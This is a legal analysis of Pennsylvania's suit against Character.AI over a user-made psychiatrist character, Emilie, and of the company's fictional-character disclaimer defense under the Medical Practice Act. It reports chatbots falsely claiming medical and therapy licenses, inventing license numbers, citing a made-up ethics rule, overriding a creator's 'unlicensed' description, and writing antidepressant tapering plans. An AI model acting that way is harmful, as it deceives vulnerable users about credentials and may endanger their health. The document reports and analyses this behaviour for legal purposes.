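# Character.AI's fictional-character disclaimers as a defense in Pennsylvania's medical impersonation suit

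## The lawsuit, the platform and the character called Emilie

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people exchange written messages with chatbots that play characters, such as a wizard from a novel, an anime villain, a famous physicist or a psychiatrist. It is owned and run by Character Technologies, Inc., a Delaware corporation with offices in Redwood City, California. On May 1, 2026, the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's doctors, sued the company over a character named Emilie. In a chat with a state investigator, Emilie had claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry with a Pennsylvania license. The company has publicly answered that users make the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that it informs people of this through notices on the site. The strength of this defense depends partly on the law and partly on who contributes what to a conversation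 on Character.AI.

### How Character.AI works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas started Character.AI after leaving their engineering jobs at Google in 2021 and opened the site to the public in September 2022, according to *Millions in revenue with chatbots*, an article from the German marketing outlet OMR. Most users come to chat with characters that other people have made, but anyone with an account can easily make one.

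The creator picks a name and writes some text. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and described the pieces. A short description serves as a subtitle next to the character's name in listings. A greeting opens every conversation. A long description, of up to 500 characters of text, lets the character describe its own traits and history. Last comes a free-form field of up to 32,000 characters, which the site calls the "definition". (In what follows, "character definition" means all the text a creator writes to tell the model whom to play, whichever box it sits in.)

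Creators wrote a long description for only 33% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's sample, and used the largest field for only 4%. A typical character on the site is therefore a name, a one-line description and an opening message, and its creator wrote almost none of what a user goes on to read.

A character's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When a user types a message, the company's software puts together a longer text, called the prompt, from which the model generates a reply in the character's voice. WarpStream's *Boring by Design*, a post by a firm that sells data infrastructure to Character.AI, lists system templates, character definitions and summaries of the earlier conversation among the prompt's contents. The character's creator doesn't take part in the chat or approve the replies,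 but has some influence after the character goes live by rating its answers. The user has a good deal of influence because the model follows the direction of the user's messages.

The Board's complaint refers to the model as the company's own. The company does run it, but no longer builds its models from scratch. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying a report by the news site 404 Media, quotes a court declaration in which the chief executive, Colin Adams, described cutting costs by "post-training open-weight models". Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters have been released for others to use, and post-training is further training that shapes how a model behaves. Futurism reported that an earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had already named DeepSeek and Meta's Llama as models the company relied on. So another firm may have done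 the first and most expensive part of the training, but Character Technologies chose the model, trained it further and used it for every character on the site.

Users find characters on Character.AI's home page or through a search box. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the case, reports over twenty million monthly active users worldwide and over eighteen million user-created characters, but the platform's size is harder to determine than these figures suggest.

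The user count comes from the company's own engineering post, *Harnessing Data at Scale* (2025), which WarpStream reproduced in February 2025, more than a year before the suit. For the character count, the state cites DemandSage, a statistics website, which credits OMR. The OMR article gives OpenAI's 2024 losses as a forecast, so it must date from about that year. The character count was therefore roughly two years old when the state filed it, and the true number was probably higher. The user count may also be low, since WarpStream's more recent post gives a figure of roughly 60 million a month. The legal claim doesn't depend on either number, but both have been widely repeated in coverage of the case.

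### The investigation

In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration set up an AI task force in the Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, to find chatbots that may be practicing a licensed profession. At the same time, the department opened an online form, a hotline and an email address for public complaints. *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, the department's web page for those complaints, warns that no AI chatbot is licensed to practice any health care profession in the state, and that chatbots can cause harm by calling themselves an "expert".

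*A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reports that the task force consists of twelve department employees, whom the department would not name, and that it had received 18 complaints by May. It is unclear why the task force turned to Character.AI in particular. A department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential", which suggests that somebody complained. But in a CNN interview excerpted in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, Shapiro recalled challenging the department to use the technology and see what risks it posed. The department may have both received a complaint and looked for risks itself.

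According to the petition, a professional conduct investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his state government email address. Using the site's prompts, he created a character of his own to interact with the others. This was probably what the site calls a persona, a short profile that describes the user to the model. The petition does not describe this character, an omission that matters because a persona can affect the model's replies.

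He then searched for "psychiatry" and got many characters. He chose Emilie, whose listing read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The second sentence assigns the user the role of patient before the chat begins.

The investigator complained of sadness, a feeling of emptiness, constant tiredness and a lack of motivation. In reply, Emilie brought up depression and offered to book him an assessment. He asked whether she could do the assessment herself, to see if medication might help. Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie also claimed that she had gone to medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years, and was fully registered, with a specialty in psychiatry, with the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom.

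He asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state. The chatbot replied, "I actually am licensed in PA", and mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia". It then gave a license number, PS306189, which is not valid for practicing medicine in Pennsylvania.

The state has quoted fragments of this exchange but has not attached a transcript to the petition. The petition also does not identify Emilie's creator or quote any of the character definition beyond the short description, and these omissions matter more for a defense based on user authorship. Either the creator or the model could have invented the medical school and the seven years of practice. The model is much more likely to have invented the Pennsylvania license, because it came up in answer to a question about the investigator's own state, and few people creating a British-trained psychiatrist would think to give her a Pennsylvania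 license.

Language models easily produce details such as license numbers, since a doctor in a story who is asked about her license will usually have one. The models can't check a number unless someone connects them to the records. Kindroid, a rival chatbot company, told Spotlight PA (2026) that its model "does not, and cannot, query the Pennsylvania medical board's actual registry". Sometimes the result is worse than an invalid number. In a headline collected by the governor's office, the television station WNEP reported that the bot had given the station's journalists a real doctor's license number.

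In the lines the state has made public, Emilie offers no diagnosis beyond the mention of depression and names no drug, dose or treatment plan. Shapiro told CNN that the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within minutes and that the information was "really dangerous". The petition gives much less support for this than for the simpler charge that the character claimed credentials it did not have.

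The petition reports approximately 45,500 "user interactions" with Emilie as of April 17, 2026, but doesn't define the term. One person can account for many interactions, so the figure is not a count of users or patients. The median character in Lee and Joseph's sample had 373 interactions, so Emilie had about 120 times as many, if the two counts measure the same thing. Their sample is older and began from creators featured on the home page. Among the site's most popular characters, OMR reported 34 million chats for a Harry Potter character and 210 million for Sukuna, an anime villain. Emilie was far less popular than these, but not so obscure that only an investigator would have found it.

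### What the state asked the court to do

The Commonwealth, acting through the Department of State and the Board, filed the petition in the Commonwealth Court, a statewide court that hears many of the suits by and against Pennsylvania's government. The case number is 220 MD 2026. Character Technologies is the only respondent, or defendant. The state has not sued Emilie's creator or any of the companies whose open-weight models Character Technologies may have used.

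The suit's single count alleges a violation of the Medical Practice Act. The Act reserves the practice of medicine to licensed doctors and forbids anyone else to "hold forth" as authorized to practice it. The Board points to the use of the title "Psychiatrist" in the chat and to the false license number given there. The lines the petition quotes from Emilie and her listing don't contain the word "psychiatrist", only "Doctor of psychiatry" and "specialty in psychiatry". The difference probably matters little, because the Act's list of forbidden titles is open-ended.

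The petition describes the company's own conduct in two different ways. In one paragraph, the Board alleges that Character Technologies practices medicine unlawfully by "allowing an AI system character" to chat with members of the public and pose to them as a licensed doctor. In a later paragraph, it alleges that the company engaged in unauthorized practice "through the use of" its AI system. Under the first description, the company fails to stop somebody else's conduct, while under the second it acts itself, using software as its instrument. The Board does not choose between the two, and much of the company's answer depends on which is right.

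The Board seeks a narrow injunction ordering the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". It does not seek damages or a fine, and it does not bring a consumer-protection claim. It also does not allege that Emilie injured anyone, because the Act allows the Board to seek an injunction without proving that any individual was harmed. The petition leaves open how the company should comply. It does not propose wording for a notice or a filter on what characters may claim, and it does not ask the court to remove medical characters from the site.

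Pennsylvania filed the suit on Friday, May 1, and announced it on Tuesday, May 5. In the announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's office described the state as "seeking a preliminary injunction", a temporary order that a court can grant early in a case to hold things in place until it decides the merits. The petition doesn't include that request. It requests a final order, which would come at the end of the case if the Board wins. A party can request temporary relief in a separate application, so the announcement isn't necessarily wrong, but anyone who read only the announcement would think the May 1 filing was more urgent than it was.

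In his CNN interview, Shapiro widened the case again by repeatedly mentioning children, whom the petition does not mention. The investigator was an adult, and Character.AI had banned minors from open-ended chats the previous autumn, after several lawsuits over child safety.

Pennsylvania had no chatbot-specific law to rely on. At least five other states had passed laws that restrict chatbots or require disclosures, White reported. In February, Shapiro had asked the legislature for a package of rules, including one that would make companies periodically remind users that they are not talking to a human. Lawmakers had not adopted the package when the Board sued. The governor was therefore seeking mandatory notices while his administration sued a company that already displayed similar ones.

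The petition never mentions those disclaimers. It quotes Emilie's listing but does not describe what else was on the investigator's screen, and the governor's release does not mention the disclaimers either. They entered public discussion of the case through the company's press statement, which Levy (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* on the day of the announcement. The state concedes nothing by omitting them, since a plaintiff has no general duty to raise the other side's defenses. It may also consider them legally irrelevant, because if the offense is complete once an unlicensed speaker claims a license, a disclaimer near the claim does not change that. But the state's account of the conversation still leaves out the feature of the page on which the company most relies.

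Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with the platform up for sale, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*.

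## What Character.AI's disclaimers say and what the company argues from them

Character Technologies emailed reporters a statement about the lawsuit on May 5, the day Pennsylvania announced it. The fullest text is in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. A spokesperson said that the company doesn't comment on pending litigation and that its "highest priority" is its users' safety and well-being. The spokesperson described the site's user-created characters as "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The company said it had taken "robust steps to make that clear", including "prominent disclaimers in every chat" telling users that a character is not a real person and that they should treat what it says as fiction. The spokesperson said it also adds disclaimers that "users should not rely on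 Characters for any type of professional advice".

The statement does not mention Emilie, the license number or the Medical Practice Act. The spokesperson said the company puts the fiction disclaimer, the notice that a character is not real, "in every chat", but did not say which chats get the advice disclaimer, the notice against relying on characters for professional advice. Emilie's chat may therefore have carried only one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) ran the two sentences together, which made it seem that both notices appear in every chat.

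### The wording and its history

For its first two years, Character.AI showed a one-line fiction disclaimer at the start of each chat. Techopedia quotes it as "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" and reports an argument that it marked the site's celebrity chatbots as parody, which US free speech law allows. This earlier legal defense concerned imitations of famous people rather than doctors.

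The company began changing the notices in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been chatting with one of its characters. It promised to add a message to each chat reminding users that the AI is not real, as The Decoder reported. A later company post, "The Next Chapter", again promised a "revised disclaimer", according to Futurism.

Character.AI introduced the new text with a set of safety changes for teenagers, which *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* dates to December 12, 2024. A reporter for The Verge visited the site and found a small note on every chatbot, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, has recorded what is probably the full wording. The notice begins "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person"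 and instructs the user to "treat everything it says as fiction". It ends by warning that what the chatbot says "should not be relied upon as fact or advice". ConductAtlas files this under the terms of service, but the wording closely matches the company's descriptions of the notice in the chat window.

The separate advice disclaimer also dates from December 2024. On the site's most popular therapist character, it said users were not talking to "a real person or licensed professional" and that nothing in the chat was a substitute for "professional advice, diagnosis, or treatment". Consumer Federation of America's complaint to regulators, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), quotes this text from tests of the site.

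Only one of the two notices, the advice disclaimer, mentions licenses. A user who asks a character whether it is licensed and sees only the fiction disclaimer has to infer that if everything the character says is fiction, its claim to be licensed is too.

It is unclear whether Emilie had the advice disclaimer. A company spokesperson told the news site Mashable, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that the extra language went on characters with "psychologist", "therapist", "doctor" or similar terms "in their names". The Verge article reported a broader rule that also covered such terms in a character's description. Emilie's name contains no medical term, so the narrower rule would not have covered her. The broader rule probably would have, because her description began "Doctor of psychiatry". The company may also have changed the rule by 2026. A screenshot of the investigator's chat would settle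 the question, but neither the state's petition nor the company's statement includes one.

### Whether the notices stay on the screen

Futurism reports that the fiction disclaimer sits at the foot of each chat, which suggests that it stays in view as the conversation grows. When the Consumer Federation of America tested the site in 2025, the advice disclaimer was visible only during the first few messages, in smaller type than the character's claim "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talking therapy). The company also left this disclaimer out of the emails it sent to bring users back to their therapist characters.

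If the layout was the same in 2026, an advice disclaimer on Emilie's page could have scrolled out of sight before the license came up. By then, the investigator had described his symptoms, discussed an assessment and heard about medical school in London. The fiction disclaimer would still have been visible below the conversation.

Observers disagree about how prominent these notices are. Feder, in a law journal, called them small and futile once a character gives advice that seems to come from a real professional. Insurance Journal's *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (2026), a reprint of the Spotlight PA investigation, described Character.AI's labels as prominent. The investigation's reporters had obtained false Pennsylvania license numbers from chatbots on five rival sites: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Some sites put their warnings only in the terms of service. Kindroid,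 for example, answered questions about its chatbot by pointing to terms that describe its products as "entertainment and creative exploration". Character Technologies has a better case than a company that relies on its terms alone, because its users see at least one notice while chatting.

### What the terms of service add

Character.AI also has terms of service, which do more to protect the company from its users than to inform them. Terms.Law (2026), which grades such documents, found in July 2026 that the company had last updated its terms on August 27, 2025. The terms cap the company's liability, release it from legal claims, set a one-year limit on bringing a claim, waive class actions and send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer and User Risk Assumption* quotes another clause, under which users bear all the risk of generated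 content and the company disclaims liability for characters that users make.

A mother from East Texas who had sued over harm to her autistic son said in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had invoked its terms to demand arbitration and to limit its liability to $100.

According to the Consumer Federation of America, Character.AI users agree not to submit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice", and the community guidelines forbid impersonating anyone in a "misleading or deceptive manner". The company could cite these rules as evidence that it doesn't want its characters to practice medicine. The federation argued instead that the company deceives people by promoting characters that its own rules prohibit.

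The ban on medical advice also fits Emilie's case poorly. It covers what users submit, and the state has shown only a two-sentence description from the character's creator, which offers no advice. The model wrote the reply in which Emilie told the investigator that an assessment was within her remit.

### The defense as an argument

The company's statement lists facts without explaining why they would defeat the state's claim. The law firm Dechert supplied a connecting step in a note for businesses in June 2026. By its account, the company contends that people who know a chat is fiction have no reasonable basis for saying that they relied on it. Dechert cites no court filing for this, and the May statement does not make the argument. With that step included, and a conclusion that answers the Board's charge, the defense runs roughly as follows:

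1. Users create the characters. (Factual.)
2. Every chat has a notice that the character is not a real person and that what it says is fiction. (Factual.)
3. A second notice warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. (Factual.)
4. A person who has had these warnings cannot reasonably believe a character's claim to be a licensed doctor. (Partly factual, because it concerns what people believe, and partly legal, because courts decide what counts as reasonable.)
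5. So the company does not hold anyone out as a doctor. (Legal.)

Users create the characters, but that fact doesn't fully support the company's defense. A user gave Emilie her name and presumably wrote her description, but the company's model generated her replies and probably invented the Pennsylvania license. Whether the law should treat those words as the user's or the company's is a separate question. It depends partly on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

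The claims about the notices are easy to check. The fiction disclaimer is well documented, but it is less certain that the advice disclaimer appeared in Emilie's case, for the reasons above. Even without it, the last line of the fiction disclaimer would have warned the investigator not to rely on what he read, though not that he was talking to someone without a license.

Whether the warnings stop users from believing a character is more open to dispute. In the company's favor, heise's *Can a chatbot pose as a doctor?* notes that Character.AI presents itself as a place for fictional role-play, unlike a general-purpose chatbot. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thought the defense "may struggle" because Emilie's claims about her credentials and abilities were so specific. A license number, given in reply to a direct question about the user's own state, looks more like information about the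 real world and is harder to dismiss than a character's statement that she is a doctor.

The final step also depends on the unstated assumption that a person holds himself out as a doctor only if a reasonable listener could believe him. Without that assumption, the company could lose even if it is right about every notice on its site.

### Three things a disclaimer can do

The company's notices and terms combine three kinds of protection. One is that a disclaimer can change what a statement means. If a reader takes "I actually am licensed in PA" together with an instruction to treat everything as fiction, the message is that a fictional doctor has a fictional license, and nobody has made a false claim.

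A disclaimer can also make a false claim unreasonable to act on without retracting it. The warning that a character's words "should not be relied upon as fact or advice" works this way, as does the argument that Dechert attributes to the company. This protection is most useful against a plaintiff who took a chatbot's advice and wants compensation. The Board does not allege that anyone relied on Emilie, so proving that nobody could reasonably have done so would not refute any allegation in the petition.

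Finally, the contract's liability cap and arbitration clause shift the risk of a false claim onto the user, whatever the user believed. They give the company little protection against Pennsylvania, which is seeking an injunction on behalf of the public, not money. The investigator presumably had to accept the terms to open his account, but the Board is not suing over any loss he suffered.

The company's best argument from its notices is therefore that they change what Emilie's words meant. How far a notice can do that is a legal question, and some legislators want to settle it by statute. On May 26, 2026, the New York Senate passed S7263A, a bill that would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling people that they are talking to a machine. Dechert reported in June that the bill was awaiting action in the state Assembly.

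### What the company has told the court

The spokesperson began the May press statement by declining to discuss the litigation. The statement does not commit the company to any position in court. To commit to one, the company would have to file a pleading, a formal document that sets out its side of the case.

The notice attached to the petition gave the company thirty days after service to file its defenses or objections. The Pennsylvania Department of State certified that it served the company on May 1, by certified mail and in person on its registered agent in Delaware, so the deadline would have been around the start of June. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of an answer, preliminary objections or a ruling in No. 220 MD 2026. Parties often agree to extensions, and the docket may contain unreported filings, so the lack of reports does not mean that the company missed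 its deadline.

The form of any response would affect when the disclaimers come up. In Pennsylvania, a defendant can attack a complaint before answering it by filing preliminary objections. If the objection is that the complaint states no valid claim, the court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and doesn't consider new ones. Disclaimers don't appear in the petition, so the company would probably have to raise them in an answer. There it would also have to respond to each of the state's allegations, including what Emilie told the investigator about her license.

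### Earlier complaints about doctors and therapists

By December 2024, Character Technologies had written a notice for characters posing as doctors and therapists, so it knew its site had them. The American Psychological Association also raised the problem in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company responded to the letter in remarks to Mashable about its disclaimers, and its response to Pennsylvania closely resembles those remarks.

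The most detailed warning came on June 10, 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent their complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. One signatory, Bucks County Consumer Protection, is a Pennsylvania agency. The groups accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of facilitating unlicensed practice. They found about sixty therapy-related characters on Character.AI besides the three they named. The most popular, called "Therapist", had more than 46 million interactions, about a thousand times as many as the petition reports for Emilie.

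When the federation's tester asked "Therapist" whether it was licensed, the chatbot claimed two counseling credentials. When the tester asked for a license number, it refused, falsely saying that its code of ethics prohibited sharing one.

The federation also made a character called "Trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a number, 5255, that the state's social work board had not issued to anyone. The tester had invited this answer by writing that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist" and asking for license numbers. Even so, the result is awkward for a defense based on users creating the characters, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the only text the creator had written about licensing.

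Some of the conduct in the complaint was more plainly the company's own. After the testers stopped using the site, Character.AI wrote and sent them emails promoting ten therapist characters, with the last email coming eighteen days later.

In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio for marketing chatbots as mental health tools. His office raised some of the same concerns as the federation, including invented qualifications and false promises of confidentiality.

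The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (January 2026) reported further tests of therapist and psychiatrist characters. At first the chatbots discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly. Later in the conversations, two of them supported tapering off antidepressants under their supervision and wrote personalized tapering plans. That is much closer to practicing medicine than anything Pennsylvania has quoted from Emilie.

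Kentucky sued the same month. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, as defendants. Bloomberg Law described the case as one about harm to minors under consumer protection and privacy laws. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that an unredacted version of the complaint accuses chatbots of encouraging self-harm and starvation. The lawsuit therefore put the company on notice of dangerous conversations in general more than of false medical credentials.

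These warnings had not ended the practice when Pennsylvania sued. *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania's Character.AI lawsuit a 'practical' first step* (Smith, 2026) reports that on May 5, 2026, the day of the state's announcement, a user-created character called "Medical professional" told a local editor that it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional". The petition cites none of the earlier complaints. They would be most useful for its allegation that the company was "allowing" characters to pose as doctors, because it is easier to show that a company allowed something it had known about for more than a year.

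## Holding oneself out as a doctor under Pennsylvania law

Before it matters whether Character Technologies allowed Emilie to claim a license, the Board has to show that the claim broke the law. Section 422.10 of the Medical Practice Act, which FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery* reproduces, bars everyone except medical doctors from four kinds of conduct:

1. Practicing medicine and surgery.
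2. Purporting to practice medicine and surgery.
3. Holding forth as authorized to practice through the use of a title.
4. Otherwise holding forth as authorized to practice.

The third prohibition includes an open-ended list of titles, such as "physician" and "doctor of a designated disease". The fourth covers any other way of claiming authority, such as quoting a license number. The Board needs to prove only one of the four.

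The Act's definitions, also on FindLaw, define a "medical doctor" as an individual licensed by the Board. They define "medicine and surgery" as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, including diagnosis and treatment "in any manner whatsoever". The definitions do not cover "purport" or "hold forth", so a court would have to rely on their ordinary meaning and on older decisions.

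The Board is suing under a different section, *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.38* (1985), which makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a license and lets the Board ask a court for an injunction. A court that finds unlawful practice "shall enjoin" the offender until he gets a license, which leaves a judge little room to refuse. Character Technologies could never get the license that would end the order, because only an individual can be a medical doctor.

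### Emilie's statements under the Act

The title in Emilie's listing, "Doctor of psychiatry", fits the third prohibition well because it is close to those in the Act and most people would read it as meaning a physician who treats mental illness. The rest of the listing, "You are her patient", is some evidence of purporting to practice. But a user presumably wrote the listing, so the company can shift blame for it more easily than for any other statement.

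Emilie's mention of depression comes closer to actual practice than anything else in the petition, but it is weak evidence of a diagnosis. A friend who heard the investigator's symptoms might have mentioned depression too, and the Pennsylvania Department of State paraphrased the remark instead of quoting it. Emilie's offer to book an assessment helps the Board more, because § 422.38 forbids even an attempt to offer medical services.

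Emilie's later reply that the assessment was "within my remit as a Doctor" uses a title and claims authority, so it fits both the third and fourth prohibitions. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, reports that the chatbot also claimed authority to prescribe medication. The petition doesn't allege this, and in the reply it quotes, Emilie claims only that she could do the assessment.

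Emilie's account of her training and career is less useful to the Board. A degree from Imperial College London would not authorize anyone to practice without a license. Her claim to have practiced for seven years might count as purporting to practice. Her claim to be registered with Britain's General Medical Council is a claim of authority, but the company could argue that the Act covers only authority to practice in Pennsylvania.

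That argument does not work for "I actually am licensed in PA". The statement claims authorization about as directly as possible, and Emilie followed it with a license number. The fourth prohibition is therefore the Board's strongest basis for its case. The law firm Cooley thought the bar for proving unauthorized practice "appears low" and that each of Emilie's claims might serve as evidence on its own. That seems right about the license, but it seems to overstate how much the medical degree claim would prove by itself.

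### Intent, belief and reliance

The Board doesn't have to show that Emilie injured anyone. Section 422.10 also doesn't require proof that the speaker meant to deceive, or that anyone believed the claim or acted on it.

Pennsylvania's rules for licensed physicians include an explicit test of deception. A physician can face discipline for advertising that is intended to deceive the public or tends to do so, according to Medical Economics' *Pennsylvania state laws and regulations that affect your medical practice*. A court could infer that the legislature deliberately left such a test out of § 422.10. The Act's criminal penalties, set out in FindLaw's *Penalties*, don't mention intent either. A first violation is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Courts sometimes read an intent requirement into a criminal statute that lacks one, but the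 Board has brought a civil suit.

The Pennsylvania decision closest to Emilie's conversation is *Commonwealth v. Allison* (Gawthrop, 1931). Harvey Allison had a sign on his office window marked "Dr. Allison". When a patient's mother asked what kind of doctor he was, he answered, "I am a medical doctor like all other doctors", and added that he had been practicing for thirty-five years. Judge Gawthrop upheld his conviction, concluding that the evidence "fully warranted" a finding that he had held himself forth as a practitioner. Gawthrop did not discuss whether the mother believed Allison or whether he had meant to deceive her.

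The resemblance is limited because Allison also examined the woman's daughter, charged $6, supplied medicine and later signed her death certificate. He conceded that he practiced the healing art, and his appeal was mainly about whether a limited license covered what he had done. The case supports the view that a false answer about one's credentials is holding forth, but Gawthrop did not have to decide whether the answer alone would have been enough.

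*Commonwealth v. Read* suggests that holding oneself out as a doctor might be an offense in Pennsylvania even without practicing medicine. E. Parker Read sold patent medicines on South Street in Philadelphia and advertised himself as "Doctor Read, Specialist". He admitted that he had no medical degree, but said that a Princeton University in Princeton, Indiana, had given him a doctorate in philosophy in his absence and without a thesis. The trial judge listed prohibited acts for the jury, including practicing medicine, holding oneself out as a practitioner and assuming a doctor's title, and told them to acquit if Read had done none of them. Judge Orlady (1921) approved that instruction, under which any one of the acts could support a conviction. Read's claimed doctorate did not protect him, even though it offered an innocent explanation for the word "Doctor".

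In an earlier case, *Commonwealth v. Byrd*, a chiropractor's window sign read "Dr. R. L. Byrd, Chiropractic". The sign told passers-by what sort of doctor he was, but that did not protect him. Orlady (1916) wrote that the legislature wanted to stop charlatans from "imposing on a credulous public" by holding themselves out in this way. Because the law was meant to protect credulous people, it leaves less room for the argument that a reasonable person would have known better.

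But imposing on people means getting them to believe something. Orlady thought that a man who advertised himself as a doctor, sought patients and charged fees could have only one motive, to make the public believe in his skill. Character Technologies could answer that it has a different motive for running a role-play site, to entertain. *Byrd* is also uncertain authority. The legal database Go Syfert lists one later decision as overruling it, although the same court was still citing it in *Read* and *Allison*.

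The Board doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived, which helps its case because its investigator was gathering evidence and presumably never believed that Emilie was a doctor. For the same reason, the company can't defend itself merely by showing that nobody could have been fooled. It would have to argue that words nobody could take seriously don't "hold forth" anyone as a doctor.

### Claiming a license without treating anyone

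The company could also reply that Emilie treated nobody. This is a good answer to the charge of practicing medicine, though it doesn't depend on whether she prescribed anything. John Seibert treated patients by manipulating their bodies, without drugs, and called his method neuropathy. Orlady (1918), in *Commonwealth v. Seibert*, upheld his conviction, reasoning that a doctor may practice by diagnosing and advising and leave the drugs to others. On that view, a psychiatric assessment done entirely in text could be medical practice, but Emilie only offered to do one.

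Orlady also described the law as covering people who diagnose or treat others "for a fee or other consideration". The investigator used a free account. Character Technologies sells a $9.99 monthly subscription, but it provides faster access to the site, not a consultation. The company could use these facts in its defense if the case depended on the actual practice of medicine. They would help less against the other prohibitions, because § 422.10 does not mention payment.

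The third and fourth prohibitions don't require treatment either. Prosecutors have long charged holding out as a separate offense. In *Commonwealth v. Martindell* (1923), Judge Linn described a chiropractor's conviction on separate counts of practicing medicine, holding himself out as a practitioner and diagnosing disease. But Martindell, Seibert, Byrd, Read and Allison all saw patients, so none of these decisions shows a court punishing someone who did nothing more than claim to be a doctor.

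They also applied a 1911 statute that forbade people to hold themselves forth "as a practitioner", whereas the 1985 Act forbids them to hold themselves forth "as authorized to practice". The newer wording suits Emilie's case better because her most specific claim was about authorization.

The lack of treatment may cause the Board more trouble when it asks for an injunction. Section 422.10 forbids holding forth, but the injunction clause in § 422.38 covers "the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The company could argue that falsely claiming a license violates the Act but is not practice, and that the Board has sued under the wrong section. To avoid this problem, the Board's petition treats the four prohibitions as the Act's definition of unauthorized practice. The heading of § 422.10, "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery", supports that reading.

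A 2008 decision of the Commonwealth Court, where Pennsylvania filed this case, helps both sides. Diane Goslin, a lay midwife, attended home births for Amish and other families. Her business cards called her a certified professional midwife, and the parties agreed that she told people she was not a state-licensed nurse-midwife. The Board found that she had practiced medicine but had not held herself out as authorized to do so. It ordered her to stop and fined her $10,000, plus $1,000 for unlicensed midwifery.

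In *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2008), Judge Friedman reversed the order, reasoning that midwifery can't in itself be the practice of medicine because the Act lets licensed nurse-midwives practice it. Judge Smith-Ribner dissented, arguing that the court should defer to the Board's expertise about what counts as medical practice. In the Character.AI case, the Board is a party asking a court to decide, and there is no Board ruling to defer to. The court has also already rejected one of the Board's broad readings of "practice".

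In a footnote, Friedman observed that the Board couldn't impose a civil penalty on someone for holding herself out as a nurse-midwife, because the penalty section applies to a person who "practices". Character Technologies could make the same argument about the injunction clause. But Friedman then noted that § 422.38 separately forbids an attempt to offer to practice as a nurse-midwife without a license. That section also applies to doctors, and Emilie's suggestion of an assessment fits its wording fairly well.

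An older decision from the state Supreme Court also supports the Board. In Seibert's appeal, the court treated practicing medicine and holding oneself out as the same thing. It wrote, in a passage Orlady quoted in *Read*, that the defendant "engaged in the practice of medicine, that is, he held himself out" as skilled in healing. The Board probably has the stronger argument, though a judge could distinguish a man with an office full of patients from a chatbot that never reached the assessment.

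### The license number

Emilie's number, PS306189, may be in the wrong format for a doctor. Pennsylvania puts letters before the digits on at least some licenses. In its March disciplinary notices, the Pennsylvania Department of State (2022) gave a barber shop's number as BO433210, and its February notices list another barber board license, BL054370. PS could therefore be the prefix for psychologists, which would fit a model playing a mental health professional. The petition doesn't explain the prefix. It states only that the number is not valid for practicing "medicine and surgery", so it could be valid for something else.

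If PS does stand for psychology, one paragraph of the Board's petition would have a small problem. In it, the Board treats the number as a claim to hold one of its own licenses, but psychology has a separate licensing board. Still, Emilie gave the number after calling herself a doctor and saying she was licensed in Pennsylvania, and few patients would know what the letters meant.

Even a real psychology license would not authorize its holder to practice medicine. Allison had a state license to treat people with herbs and massage, but Gawthrop held that the license was no defense to acting as a doctor.

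### Injunctions against unlawful conduct

If the Board applies for a preliminary injunction, it will ordinarily have to show that it needs the order to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't adequately repair. It must also show that refusing the order would do more injury than granting it and that it has a clear right to relief, according to a Pennsylvania Supreme Court opinion in a gas-drilling case. Irreparable harm would normally be hard to prove without an injured patient.

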